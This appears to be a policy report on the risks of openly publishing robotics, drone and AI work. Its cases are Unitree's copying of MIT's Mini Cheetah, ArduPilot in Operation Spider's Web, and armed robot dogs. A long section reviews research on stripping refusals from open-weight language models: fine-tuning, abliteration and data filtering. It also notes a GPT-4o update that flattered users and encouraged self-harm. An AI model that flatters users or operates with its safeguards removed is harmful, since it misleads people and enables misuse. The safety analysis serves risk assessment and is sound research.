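MIT had not released the Mini Cheetah's mechanical files. In April 2019 a reader of Katz's blog post *Hello There, Mini Cheetah* (2019) asked whether he lacked the files or was unable to share them, and he answered, "Licensing." By that October, a complete copy was on sale on AliExpress for about $12,000, according to Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019). Withholding the files had delayed the copiers by a few months at most. In 2023, when someone asked whether a commercial product would need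 a licence, Katz replied that it would not.

A Hackaday reader who had bought two of the seller's early copies of the actuator had no complaint about the motor and gearbox but called the control board useless, because it could draw 1 amp in one direction and 15 in the other. Katz's control software was free to download, but the seller had used a simpler controller. One complaint in a comment section is weak evidence, though it fits Righetti and Boulanin's warning that publication alone doesn't make work usable.

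Later copies were much better. Katz bought one through a contact at the Shenzhen company Dogotix, found that it could do a backflip, and took it apart. The manufacturer had copied his squash-ball feet and a three-piece upper leg that this robot didn't need. Katz had designed that leg for a different layout and reused it because he had already machined the parts. Such leftovers are strong evidence of copying, since an engineer starting afresh would have had no reason to include them.

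The manufacturer had also made improvements. It cast the main leg and actuator parts instead of machining them. It added overcurrent protection and a cheap magnetic sensor, so the owner no longer had to switch the robot on in one exact pose. Katz thought the drive belts and their tensioners were worse than his. Even this close copy took manufacturing and design work that MIT had not published.

### What Unitree took from MIT and Penn

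Unitree, which came to dominate the market, drew on the American research, but how much is harder to measure because its founder was building robot dogs before Katz wrote his thesis.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | Kim's laboratory publishes its low-gear-ratio approach |
| 2013–2015 | Wang Xingxing, a student at Shanghai University, builds a robot dog called XDog |
| 2016 | The Penn researchers publish their design. Wang finishes his thesis and founds Unitree. |
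| 2018 | Katz finishes his thesis |
| 2019 | MIT presents Mini Cheetah, and copies of the whole robot are on sale by October |
| 2021 | Unitree receives a US patent on a robot dog's leg drive |
| 2023 | Unitree launches the Go2 |

A former US defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project told Martina that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on this military-funded work. Katz said the Go series' dimensions were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". João Ramos, who worked in the MIT laboratory at the same time, said Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design. The researchers had published their findings to stimulate progress in the field, and Unitree did not steal them or use them underhandedly.

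Matching dimensions suggest that Unitree's engineers worked from Mini Cheetah, but they show little about the parts inside. A resemblance can also mislead. Soon after Wang founded the company, Digital Trends' *Chinese knock-off of Boston Dynamics's Spot robot looks virtually identical* compared an early Unitree robot to Spot. Spot uses different technology from the MIT and Penn designs. Some witnesses also have an interest in the story, since Kenneally later founded Ghost Robotics, a competitor of Unitree.

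XDog cannot have come from Katz's thesis, because Wang built it about three years earlier. According to ICRA 2024's biography *Xingxing Wang*, XDog ran on a low-cost brushless motor with an external rotor, so Wang had already seen the value of cheap motors. But his 2016 thesis cites the MIT laboratory's earlier work, calls its contributions "pioneering" and refers to Kenneally's Penn paper. An anonymous roboticist who annotated ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* wrote that much of XDog's hardware and control methods came from published designs by Kim at MIT and Dan Koditschek at Penn.

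Published research therefore probably helped Unitree twice, first when the papers from 2012 onwards gave Wang an approach that worked, and later when the Go series took its layout from Mini Cheetah. Unitree says on its website that it developed its own motors, gear units, controllers and some of its sensors. It also holds the patent on Wang and Yang's leg drive, *Leg power system structure of electrically driven four-legged robot* (2021). This is compatible with what Katz and Ramos say, because a company can copy a robot's layout and still design its own motors. The patent is evidence that Unitree did some engineering of its own, but not of how much that engineering contributed to the robot's success.

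### Whether Unitree used MIT's control code

MIT also released the software that made Mini Cheetah move. Di Carlo (2020), in *Software and control design for the MIT Cheetah quadruped robots*, describes a program that keeps the robot balanced by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem on a simplified model of its body. The example code can make the robot walk, run and do a backflip, and seven other research groups were already using the software in 2020. It has the permissive MIT licence, according to the listing of one fork in Ecosyste.ms' *Cheetah-Software*. The GitHub page of the MIT Biomimetic Robotics Lab lists 957 forks of the software, two and a half times as many as legged_gym has.

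There is no public evidence that Unitree used this code. It could have done so lawfully, and a private copy would not show up in GitHub's count. But XDog could already walk in 2016, so Wang had some control software of his own years before. Unitree's engineers could also have read MIT's papers and written their own version of the method, which would leave no trace in the code.

The well-documented case of copied code came later, when Unitree built its training package on ETH Zurich's legged_gym. Unitree now also benefits from open research that it doesn't have to copy. Its robots let users command the motors directly, whereas Boston Dynamics charges an annual fee for the same access to Spot. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) explains that many university laboratories therefore buy Unitree's cheaper Go2 and publish software that runs on it. Much of the commercial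 benefit of free code goes to whoever sells the cheapest machine that can run it.

### Why Unitree outsold its American rivals

Kenneally's company, Ghost Robotics, started from the same research as Unitree and was at least as close to it, but the two companies have had very different results, according to figures from Martina.

| | Unitree | Ghost Robotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | More than 18,000 robot dogs and 5,500 humanoids in 2025 | About 1,000 Vision 60 robot dogs in total |
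| Price | $1,600 for the Go2, and under $100,000 in the US for the industrial B series | $165,000 and up for the Vision 60 |
| Main customers | Laboratories, consumers and industry | Military and government |
| Value | About $9 billion before its stock market debut in August 2026 | About $400 million, judging by the sale of a 60 percent stake for $240 million in 2024 |

The Vision 60 is built for harsh environments, so the B series is a fairer comparison than the Go2. The B series is still much cheaper than the Vision 60.

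Both companies had the research, which Kenneally had helped write, so publication can't explain this gap. Katz knew his actuator better than anyone but decided not to manufacture it because he thought there would be no market. Dogotix had nearly all of Mini Cheetah, but by the time Katz asked for one, his contact there had stopped making them.

Unitree's own engineering explains more. Ramos told Martina that the company did the "proper engineering" needed for a mass-produced robot, and the prices support him. The parts for twelve of Katz's actuators would have cost about $3,600, more than twice the $1,600 price of a complete Go2. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a robot dog's parts, and Unitree does not sell at a loss. Even if the Go2's parts cost as much as the finished robot, its twelve actuators could cost at most 70 percent of $1,600.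 That is about $93 each, less than a third of the $300 for each of Katz's. Part of the saving comes from buying in bulk, since Katz's estimate was for fewer than 50 units.

Unitree was able to cut costs this far partly because of where it is based. Many makers of motors, gears and other components are close to its base in Hangzhou, and China dominates the refining of the minerals used in motor magnets. Chinese suppliers sell lidar, a laser sensor that maps the surroundings, for a few hundred dollars, while Western models can cost close to $2,000. Even Ghost Robotics buys some parts from China. It moved its motor supply to South Korea about two years ago but still finds Chinese magnets hard to replace.

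The remaining explanation for Unitree's low prices is subsidy. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, found a Chinese government document that says that when Unitree faced collapse in 2017, emergency funding "brought it back to life". The city of Hangzhou also supports the company heavily through a $14 billion technology fund. This is consistent with the finding that Unitree makes a profit on its robots, because the 2017 rescue could have saved the company without funding its low prices in 2025.

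No one can give each of these causes a percentage, since the company might have failed if any one of them had been missing. The published research helps explain why cheap electric robot dogs exist, while the suppliers and the engineering better explain why most of them are Chinese. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree had about 70 percent of the world market by unit sales in 2023.

None of the American robotics researchers Martina interviewed wanted to keep such work secret. They thought the government should instead help companies turn research into products quickly. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at Penn, said the United States needs capital, skilled workers and parts suppliers. The Army Research Laboratory also defended publication as important to scientific progress. Katz said robotics had advanced a lot because actuators became easy to buy. Most of the experts supported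 the July ban on new foreign robots but did not expect it to create an American industry.

Researchers' argument against secrecy is a good one in this case, though one would expect them to oppose it anyway because their careers depend on publishing. Secrecy would have had to begin by 2012, years before anyone could have foreseen a $1,600 robot dog. It would also have withheld the same papers from American start-ups, without giving them cheaper motors.

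### Armed robot dogs

Chinese state media have shown armed Unitree robots several times. Television footage shows a modified B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. Kharon reports that in April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back and a visible logo of Unitree's Go2 model. That July a college in Chongqing described a training exercise with two armed Unitree robots, one of which launched a rocket across an athletic field.

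In autumn 2023, US Marines also attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and fired it remotely. The US Army had obtained a waiver that September to buy two Go2s, on the grounds that American manufacturers could not supply enough robots "of a satisfactory quality". Martina could not establish whether the Army bought them.

Unitree, which signed the 2022 pledge against arming robots, says that its products are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. It is unclear how the military got the robots in the videos, but university sales are a possible route. Kharon reviewed procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research or for government or military manufacturing. One customer, the North University of China, stated in 2022 that it was buying a Unitree product for "weapon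 science and technology". These records are good evidence that Unitree's robots reach weapons researchers, but they don't connect any particular sale to the robots in the videos.

The videos are also weak evidence of military value. Analysts told Kharon that robot dogs probably have limited use on the battlefield for now. A propaganda film can also leave out the takes in which the robot missed its target.

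An army that arms a robot dog this way buys a finished machine and adds a weapon, so it doesn't need to download anything. The published research contributed indirectly, by helping to make the machine cheap, but an army can usually afford a more expensive one. The Chinese military also has other suppliers. In October 2025, state media showed another company's "Robot Wolf" machines in mock beach landings. Without Unitree, it would probably have had fewer robot dogs or paid more for them, but the military would still have had some.

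### What ArduPilot does

For drones, people copy a working program called ArduPilot, a free autopilot for aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, built an early prototype from a Lego robotics kit and started a website for hobbyists in 2007. He turned the idea into ArduPilot with Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short, and volunteers in many countries have improved it since.

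A four-rotor drone would tip over almost at once without correction. The autopilot software reads the motion sensors hundreds of times a second, works out how far the drone is tilting, and speeds up or slows down each motor to keep it level. Another part of the program compares the drone's position with a planned route and tilts the drone slightly towards the next point. The pilot can leave the balancing, and if necessary the navigation, to the software. People use the same functions to photograph crops and survey land.

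Most of the value of copied autopilot code comes from its testing. A good engineering student can write a simple program that keeps a drone level on a calm day, but handling gusts, a failing sensor or a lost radio signal is much harder. ArduPilot's users have been finding and fixing such problems for 18 years, and an unintended user who copies the code gets those fixes too.

### Operation Spider's Web

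On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian airbases with more than 100 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in modified containers on trucks. One target was in the Irkutsk region, almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine. Rudra reports in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* that videos of the operation show the operators using ArduPilot to set flight paths and manage navigation. Human pilots were also involved, and the videos don't show how much of the flying they did and how much ArduPilot did.

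Ukraine claimed to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers, but the United States estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). The American estimate is the more independent of the two, although the United States was one of Ukraine's main supporters.

A 2025 journal article, *ArduPilot*, puts the damage at $7 billion and 34 percent of Russia's strategic bomber fleet. If that percentage refers to the 41 aircraft that Ukraine claimed, the fleet numbered about 120, and the American estimate would mean that the drones hit about 17 percent of it and destroyed about 8 percent. That is still a heavy loss from drones that cost very little compared with a bomber.

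ArduPilot's founders were astonished. "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome," Short wrote. Ukraine was an unintended user, whatever one thinks of its cause. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-source advocacy group OpenUK, pointed out to Hamill that Russia could use ArduPilot just as well.

The SBU had to supply nearly everything else. It planned the operation for 18 months, brought the drones and their explosives across a hostile border, hid them near the bases and kept the plan secret. The drones needed an autopilot, but it was probably among the easiest parts of the operation to replace. PX4, another free autopilot, does a similar job, and companies sell closed-source ones. Ukraine also has a large drone industry whose engineers could have written a program for this one task within 18 months.

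Brock compares restricting open-source software because of the attack to banning knives after a stabbing. The comparison is fair for Ukraine, which would have found another autopilot. It works less well for a group without engineers, which could not replace a tested autopilot as easily as a criminal could replace a knife.

### Racing drones and armed groups

Ukraine also uses Betaflight, a free program for racing drones, in many of the small attack drones that its pilots steer by camera. Betaflight is a fork of an earlier program, Cleanflight. It is designed mainly to make a drone respond quickly and precisely to the pilot, who does the navigating. Because hobbyists had used it for years, Ukraine could buy cheap circuit boards that already ran it and recruit pilots who already knew it.

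Open drone software mostly saves a state at war money and time. If a commercial alternative cost $20 per drone, an invented but plausible price, a million drones would cost $20 million more, which Ukraine could have paid. Switching to unfamiliar software during the war would have been a more serious problem, because Ukraine would have had to retrain pilots and test new equipment.

Armed groups have fewer alternatives to open code, but they don't always need it either. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria dropped small explosives from drones, many of them shop-bought quadcopters that came with the manufacturer's flight software. Open ground-control software, which displays a drone's position on a map and lets the operator plan a route, is more useful to a group that builds its own aircraft. Such a group would probably find it hard to write an equivalent, so the marginal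 risk from open code is highest in that case, though it is lower if a shop-bought drone can do the same job.

### What would have happened without the open work

The table gives a rough judgement for each user, based on what would have happened if the whole category of open work had been missing. We compare against the whole category because removing only one project would often have changed little.

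| User | What the open work supplied | What the user added | Likely result without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, before he founded Unitree | A proven approach to electric legs | XDog and its cheap motors | Delay, perhaps of some years |
| Unitree, for the Go series | The layout of Mini Cheetah | Mass production, parts and software | Delay, perhaps of a year |
| Sellers of Mini Cheetah copies | Nearly the whole design | Moulds, some better electronics, assembly | No product |
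| Armies that arm robot dogs | A lower price, indirectly | The robot, the weapon and the operators | Higher cost |
| The SBU in Operation Spider's Web | A tested autopilot | Planning, smuggling, explosives and pilots | Higher cost and some delay |
| A small group that builds its own drones | An autopilot and route planning | The aircraft and its load | Possibly no working drone |
| A small group that buys its drones | Little or nothing | Money and a load | No difference |

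The estimate of a one-year delay to the Go series is based on how fast both sides worked. Katz spent about two years on Mini Cheetah, and copiers were selling the whole robot about a year after his thesis appeared. Wang said in 2021 that Unitree had released at least one or two products every year since its launch, so it could probably have found a good layout by trial and error fairly soon. The delay to XDog is harder to guess because Wang learned from MIT's papers that electric legs with low gear ratios worked, and nobody knows how long he would have taken to try them without that example.

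In these cases, the open work contributed more to users who were less able to build the technology themselves. A small company that sold copies depended on it completely, while a state could have managed without it, though with more difficulty. But the users who stand to gain most from a download have so far done less visible harm with it than states have, partly because they also lack the other things an operation like Spider's Web requires.

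Better evidence could replace some of these guesses. For Unitree, dated design files from 2016 to 2021 would be the most useful, because they would show whether the Go layout changed after Katz's thesis or after the first photographs of Mini Cheetah. Without those files, an engineer could take apart an early Go robot and look for leftovers like the three-piece leg. Comparing the robot's original software with MIT's could reveal copied code, though not a copied method. Unitree's accounts from 2017 would show how close the company came to failing without state money.

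The SBU could explain why it chose ArduPilot for its drones, how much its engineers changed the software and what else they tried. Investigators who recover drones from armed groups could record which software the drones run and whether the group built or bought them. Comparing a few dozen such records with those from similar groups that used only shop-bought drones would give better evidence of the marginal risk of open autopilots than another famous attack by a state.

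## Whether safeguards survive modification

A language model may refuse to help with weapons, and software may cap a robot's speed or keep it out of certain areas. If these safeguards stayed in place after copying, unintended users could do less with the copies, and publishers could worry much less about who downloads their work.

### Why a download is harder to protect

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testing showed that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

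Someone who has downloaded a model can edit its code, retrain its weights and test the result as often as they like without anyone seeing. A failed attempt wastes only a little computing time.

Some safeguards, such as content filters, are outside the model. A robot's geofence or speed limit can be a few lines of code between the policy and the motors, and anyone with the code can delete them. Similarly, a fork of openpilot, a free driver-assistance program, can remove its driver monitoring. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute, external safeguards are trivial to disable but still help against accidents and unsophisticated users. Other developers can also build them into products.

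A robot manufacturer can also build the speed limit into the machine, for example with locked motor controllers or motors that can't exceed it. This protects people from that robot, but not from a different robot running a copy of the code.

Other safeguards are in the weights. Developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, or they keep dangerous subjects out of its training data. To remove these safeguards, a user has to change the model itself rather than delete a line of code. The user can fine-tune the model or suppress the internal signals that lead to a refusal, a method called abliteration. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because others have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled.

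### A simple cost model

A safeguard in a download works by adding a cost. Let *R* be the cost of removing it, including time and skill, and *A* the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same capability. The user pays whichever is lower:

cost of the capability = min(*R*, *A*)

The user gives up only if this is more than they are willing to pay. Suppose a curious hobbyist would pay $50, a small criminal group $10,000 and a state $10 million. These amounts and those in the table are invented.

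| Safeguard | Cost of removal (*R*) | Cheapest alternative (*A*) | Cost of the capability | Who gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | $100 | $30,000 | $100 | The hobbyist |
| Filtered training data | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | The hobbyist and the group |
| Much better filtering | $500,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | The hobbyist and the group |
| Filtered data, but someone has posted a copy with the knowledge restored | $50,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nobody |

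Filtering the data helps a great deal in this example, but making the filter ten times harder to undo adds no further benefit, because users turn to the alternative. The last row is the most worrying for publishers because only one person has to remove the safeguard. If that person shares the result, everyone else can download it.

The easiest alternative for attackers also changes as other developers release models, so the marginal-risk test needs a new baseline each time it is applied. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports a UK AISI finding that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by about four months. On that evidence, even a perfect safeguard on a new open model might delay attackers by only a few months, unless other developers' models are equally well protected.

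### How well trained refusals hold up

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open language models with up to 8 billion weights. Other researchers had hardened five of the models against tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful version. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

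Tampering can also make a model less capable. When the researchers tampered with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B only to maximise its harm score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model this weak would be of little use to a criminal, so the main results include only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their original accuracy.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Early tests suggest that larger models are no more resistant. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning with just 64 harmful examples, while the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83 with the same method.

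Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless training data, and these also raised the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions can therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals, and may not notice unless it tests for this.

### Training a model to resist tampering

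Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) published a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack fails, and repeats this many times. The researchers reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues attacked a model that TAR's inventors had hardened and released. Its worst-case score was about 0.76, which is still high and only 0.12 below the ordinary version's. Even before the attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18 percent, against 45 percent for the ordinary version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When the team applied TAR to three models, the average score under malicious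 tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of them and did not improve on the other two.

This gap between first claims and later tests is common. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that the inventors train against a narrow set of attacks, while an attacker can use any method.

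The defences did better against weak attacks. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the attacker had at most 64 steps, and only 2 percent of the training examples were harmful. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the two defences in that experiment still scored at least 0.82. Such methods might protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but they would not stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

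### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text. A milder version had a small language model check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

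They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose defences were added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

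This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside a downloadable model, but the 10,000 steps of hostile training used about 1,800 times fewer tokens than the original training. The hostile training took 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each, so computing is not the obstacle to such an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data might be expensive. They attacked their models by training them on 24,453 documents from WMDP, a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find experts, to assemble something similar. The estimate is uncertain, and, as in the fourth row of the cost table, one attacker who paid this could share the retrained model.

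The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats by using a relevant scientific abstract that the researchers put in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker who can find the right papers could also read them without a model, so this weakness matters most if the model is better than the attacker at finding or understanding them.

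The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, which are an imperfect measure of danger. On the original WMDP biology test, someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right. The team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, but a good score still doesn't show that a model could help anyone in a laboratory. The tested models were also weaker than other open models of their size.

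### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that an outsider could make. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps a seven-figure computing budget, and they used the company's own training software.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger.

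- **Biology.** The model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.
- **Hacking.** The training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. It scored below o3.

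OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach the "High" level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The refusals gave almost no protection against this attacker. OpenAI could defend the release because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without refusals, but that defence gets weaker as models become more capable.

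The study also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models may differ in other ways, and half of a large dataset may still be plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove a subject altogether. Together, the results suggest that filtering has to be thorough to work.

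OpenAI was judging its own product. It did not fine-tune the competing open models, so it probably underestimated what those models could do. It also had few examples of some skills, and none of real, previously unknown software flaws. Still, in March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

### What governments have tested

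*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the open model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

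The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 may be worse than CAISI's first result because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose.

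Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks either. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model before Moonshot published its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. In the cost model, *R* is zero for a task that the model never refuses, so only the model's limited ability constrains an attacker.

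CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's pilot study of terrorist misuse, included abliterated open models and found almost no guardrails.

Governments can learn something about modified versions of an open model by testing the published version's ability, because removing refusals leaves most of that ability intact. They learn much less from how often the published version refuses. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though not necessarily correctly. Some people conclude that testing published open models is of little use, since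 criminals will use modified ones. The essay rejects this conclusion on the grounds that people can also remove the safety features of closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. That is a weaker reason to test open models and only partly convincing, because a company can monitor and refuse fine-tuning on its own servers.

### Why filtering offers little for robots

All of these experiments used language models, so they provide no direct evidence of how long a limit trained into a robot's control policy would last. There are good reasons to expect such a limit to offer less protection than one in a language model.

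Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can learn these without any particular document. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability, such as attacking computers, that is closely tied to a useful one, such as defending them.

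Walking and navigating are even harder to divide into safe and dangerous skills. A robot that carries parcels and one that carries explosives need the same balance, footing on stairs and route-finding, so the training data has no dangerous part to remove. A developer could leave out stairs or high speeds, but the parcel robot would lose those abilities too.

Filtering might do slightly more for robot foundation models. A developer could exclude demonstrations that show someone handling a weapon, but the model would still learn to grasp, carry and place objects. An unintended user could then fine-tune it on the missing tasks, just as ordinary users fine-tune it for their own. Some of these models take spoken or written instructions, and a developer could train them to refuse harmful ones. But where the robot has a separate walking policy, a user can bypass the refusal by sending that policy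 a speed and a heading directly.

Retraining is also cheap. Someone who can train a new policy doesn't need to remove the safeguard from an existing one, so the cost of training from scratch limits how much protection a safeguard can give. That cost can be millions of dollars for a large language model. But if the graphics card drew 350 watts, the four-hour training run for the G1 humanoid used only about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 30 cents' worth of electricity at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with some hours of an engineer's time included, a safeguard in the weights can't add much to the cost of an unrestricted walking policy while good training pipelines are free. Limits in the robot's locked hardware are more promising, because replacing the robot costs thousands of dollars.

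### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Researchers now use steps, tokens, compute or effort to measure how well safeguards resist removal, which makes their results hard to compare. The cost of removal in dollars would be a more useful measure. Before each leading open model is released, independent teams could get fixed budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million to remove its safeguards, and then report how capable the modified model is. The results would show which users a safeguard deters, and whether it deters anyone once another model's safeguards are cheaper to remove.

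Someone with enough money should test data filtering by training two copies of a large, current model, one with the filter and one without. They could then fine-tune the filtered copy on datasets of different sizes and quality until it matches the other. If a few hundred ordinary papers are enough, the knowledge is easy to restore, but if it takes thousands of documents chosen by experts, filtering is a serious barrier for small groups.

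Both copies should also have web search and be tested on long, realistic tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject searches less effectively than one that has it. If both search equally well, filtering provides very little protection once a model is online.

A test for robots would be much cheaper. A laboratory could train a walking policy that never exceeds 1 metre per second and ask three teams to make the same robot walk at 2 metres per second. The first team would get only the weights, the second would get the weights and the training pipeline, and the third would start from legged_gym without the laboratory's policy. If the third team finished as quickly as the other two, the speed limit in the weights would have added no protection.

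## Whether licences and project rules bind people who fork

Even when anyone can delete a safeguard, people may keep it if deleting it would mean losing a legal permission, a respected name or a service they rely on. openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance program, is a good test of this. It keeps a car in its lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. It works in more than 200 car models and has thousands of forks.

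### How openpilot keeps the driver in charge

comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* sets out three principles. The driver must always pay attention, so a camera watches for signs of distraction. The driver must be able to take over immediately, for example by pressing the brake. And the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

The company's *Safety* page quantifies the last principle. At the strongest steering the limits allow, the car takes about 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side, so a steering fault could take it over the line in less than a second. An alert driver might just catch the fault in that time, but someone looking at a phone would not, so a fork that removes the driver monitoring also makes the steering limit less useful.

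A separate small computer called the panda connects openpilot to the car's internal network, and its software enforces the override and the steering limit. The panda passes on driving commands only while cruise control is on, and stops as soon as the driver presses the brake. It also restricts the commands themselves, so a mistake by the neural network can't jerk the wheel beyond the limit.

According to comma.ai, people who fork openpilot can replace the driving model, change the screen or add sensors without affecting its basic protections, as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

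### What comma.ai can take away

openpilot has the permissive MIT licence, so a fork that removes the driver monitoring doesn't infringe comma.ai's copyright. The company instead relies on two things that the licence doesn't give away, its trademark and its servers.

comma.ai's rules for openpilot forbid forks from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark, and it must keep and pass the full set of safety tests, including new tests for whatever it changed. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans both its developers and its users from the company's servers, where owners can view recordings of their drives.

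sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* shows how a fork can go along with this. Its official versions follow comma.ai's policy, and the project threatens violators with a ban from its own channels as well. Among the changes it prohibits are weaker driver monitoring, keeping control of the car's speed after the driver presses the brake, and resuming that control automatically when the driver releases it.

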